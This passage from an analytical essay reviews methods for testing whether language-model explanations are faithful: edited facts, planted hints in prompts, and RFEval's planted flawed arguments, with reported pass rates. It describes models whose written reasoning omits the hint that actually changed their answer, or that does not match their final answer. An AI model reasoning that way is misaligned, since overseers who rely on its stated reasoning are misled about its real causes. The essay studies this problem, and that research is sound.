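The method assumes that the edited fact is the reason for the model's answer. One of Zaman and Srivastava's examples casts doubt on this. The prompt contains the edited fact that the baseball player Satchel Paige plays hurling, and the question is whether he plays baseball. The model gave "no" a probability of 0.96 with the full explanation, but only 0.05 when the researchers cut the explanation to "Satchel Paige profess", although the edited fact was still in the prompt. The broken word may have confused the model, but the fact alone was evidently not enough to produce the answer. A better check would keep only items that each version of the model answers correctly without any explanation.

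The method also works only for metrics that can score an explanation supplied to them and give each item its own score. Word insertion doesn't qualify because it makes the model write a new explanation, and its correlational versions give only one score for a whole dataset. The tests that researchers run most often on e-SNLI, ECQA and ComVE therefore haven't been validated this way.

### Hints in the prompt

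Another way to establish a cause is to plant a hint. Miles Turpin and colleagues (2023) ran the experiment in which the correct option was always in the same position. According to Parcalabescu and Frank, they also added suggested answers to prompts and edited questions to invite stereotypes. An explanation counts as unfaithful if the hint changes the answer but doesn't appear in the reasoning. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues applied this approach to newer models that reason at length before answering.

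A planted hint works like an inserted word, but a model can't pass the test just by writing a good explanation, because people don't normally justify an answer by saying that somebody suggested it or that it was in the usual position.

Parcalabescu and Frank object that a model may not recognize the hint, in which case nobody should expect the explanation to mention it. This is a good reason not to accuse the model of hiding something, but the explanation still leaves out a cause of the answer.

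Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that an explanation that omits a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, since a short text can't include everything that affected an answer. In their tests on questions that take several steps of reasoning, other metrics judged many of the explanations that omitted the hint to be faithful, more than half for some models. Models also mentioned hints much more often when they were allowed to generate more text.

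The omission rate depends on the budget, which is a good reason not to treat it as a fixed property of a model. The agreement of other metrics is weaker evidence, because such metrics were unreliable in the pair's own earlier study. If the hint changed the answer, an explanation that doesn't mention the hint leaves out what a reader most needs to know, even if the rest is accurate.

### Mistakes planted in the reasoning

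*RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) plants a flawed argument in the model's reasoning instead of a hint in the prompt. Its 7,186 items cover seven tasks, including mathematics, programming, legal questions and judging whether a scientific paper should be accepted. OpenAI's o3 wrote a plausible argument for a wrong answer to each question. GPT-5 screened the arguments, and graduate students checked a sample. The researchers then placed the argument at the start of the model's reasoning, as if the model had written it, and let the model continue.

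They use only items on which the model's original reasoning reached a different conclusion from the planted argument. An item counts as faithful if it meets three conditions:

- In the original output, the reasoning and the answer support the same conclusion.
- In the new output they do too, or the model says what was wrong before it changes its conclusion.
- The new reasoning or answer reaches a different conclusion from the original.

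Across 12 open models, 49.7% of the outputs failed. Qwen3 32B had the highest pass rate, at 73%, and Magistral Small had the lowest, at 26%. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b passed 28% of the time. By task, pass rates ranged from 24% for programming to 70% for legal questions. The most common failure was an inconsistent output after the planted argument, such as when a model dropped the argument and gave the right answer without mentioning the error.

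Further training also lowered pass rates. MiMo 7B passed on 60% of items after training on worked examples and on 46% after additional reinforcement learning, which rewards good results. Olmo 3 7B's rate fell from 61% to 51%. Han and colleagues suggest that current rewards depend on the format and the final answer but not on whether the reasoning leads to that answer. After they adjusted for differences between models and tasks, accuracy was almost uncorrelated with the pass rate (0.09).

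The third condition has a serious flaw. The definition counts an item as unfaithful even if the model notices the planted error, explains it and returns to its original answer, because its conclusion has not changed. Some of the low scores may therefore reflect resistance to bad arguments. Han and colleagues report that inconsistency caused more failures than a lack of effect, so the flaw doesn't account for the whole result, but it makes the pass rates a poor basis for ranking models.

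RFEval also tests something narrower than the hint experiments do. It shows whether an answer follows from the text before it or openly departs from it, but not whether an explanation correctly describes how a model reaches an answer when nobody interferes.

### Do results on ordinary questions carry over?

These designs establish different things about the cause of an answer.

| Design | What researchers change | What they learn about the cause |
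|---|---|---|
| Human rationale from e-SNLI, ECQA or ComVE | Nothing | Why a person would give the gold label |
| Inserted word or edited pair | A few words of the question | Those words affected the answer |
| Edited fact | A fact in the prompt or the weights | Which fact should be the reason, if the edit worked |
| Planted hint | A cue that is no good reason for an answer | The cue affected the answer |
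| Planted argument | The start of the model's reasoning | Whether the answer follows the written reasoning |

If researchers change a word in an e-SNLI item and the model's answer changes, they have established a cause as firmly as they could with a hint. But that cause is usually something a sensible person would mention too, so a model can score high on these items and low on hints.

Parcalabescu and Frank ran both tests on the same models using e-SNLI. Leaving out GPT-2, an average of 41% of explanations counted as faithful on the word insertion test and 17% on the hint test. Llama 2 7B scored highest on word insertion, at 65%, but only 1% on hints. The rank correlation between the two tests was about 0.3. The comparison is imperfect because the models explained after answering in one test and before answering in the other, and most of them were bad at the task. But the results don't support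 using the faithfulness rate on ordinary items to estimate the rate on items with planted hints.

The training experiments support the same conclusion, because learning to mention influential random words did little to make models mention influential hints. Even within RFEval, pass rates differed so much between tasks that the average for one task is a poor guide to another.

Researchers could combine the two approaches by giving a model a known reason on e-SNLI. They could train it on pairs in which, for example, every hypothesis containing the word "today" has the label "contradiction". After checking that the word alone decides the model's label, they would know the reason for those answers. They could then see which tests give low scores to explanations that don't mention the word. Unlike fact editing, this would also work for word insertion, because the model could write a new explanation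 for each changed input.
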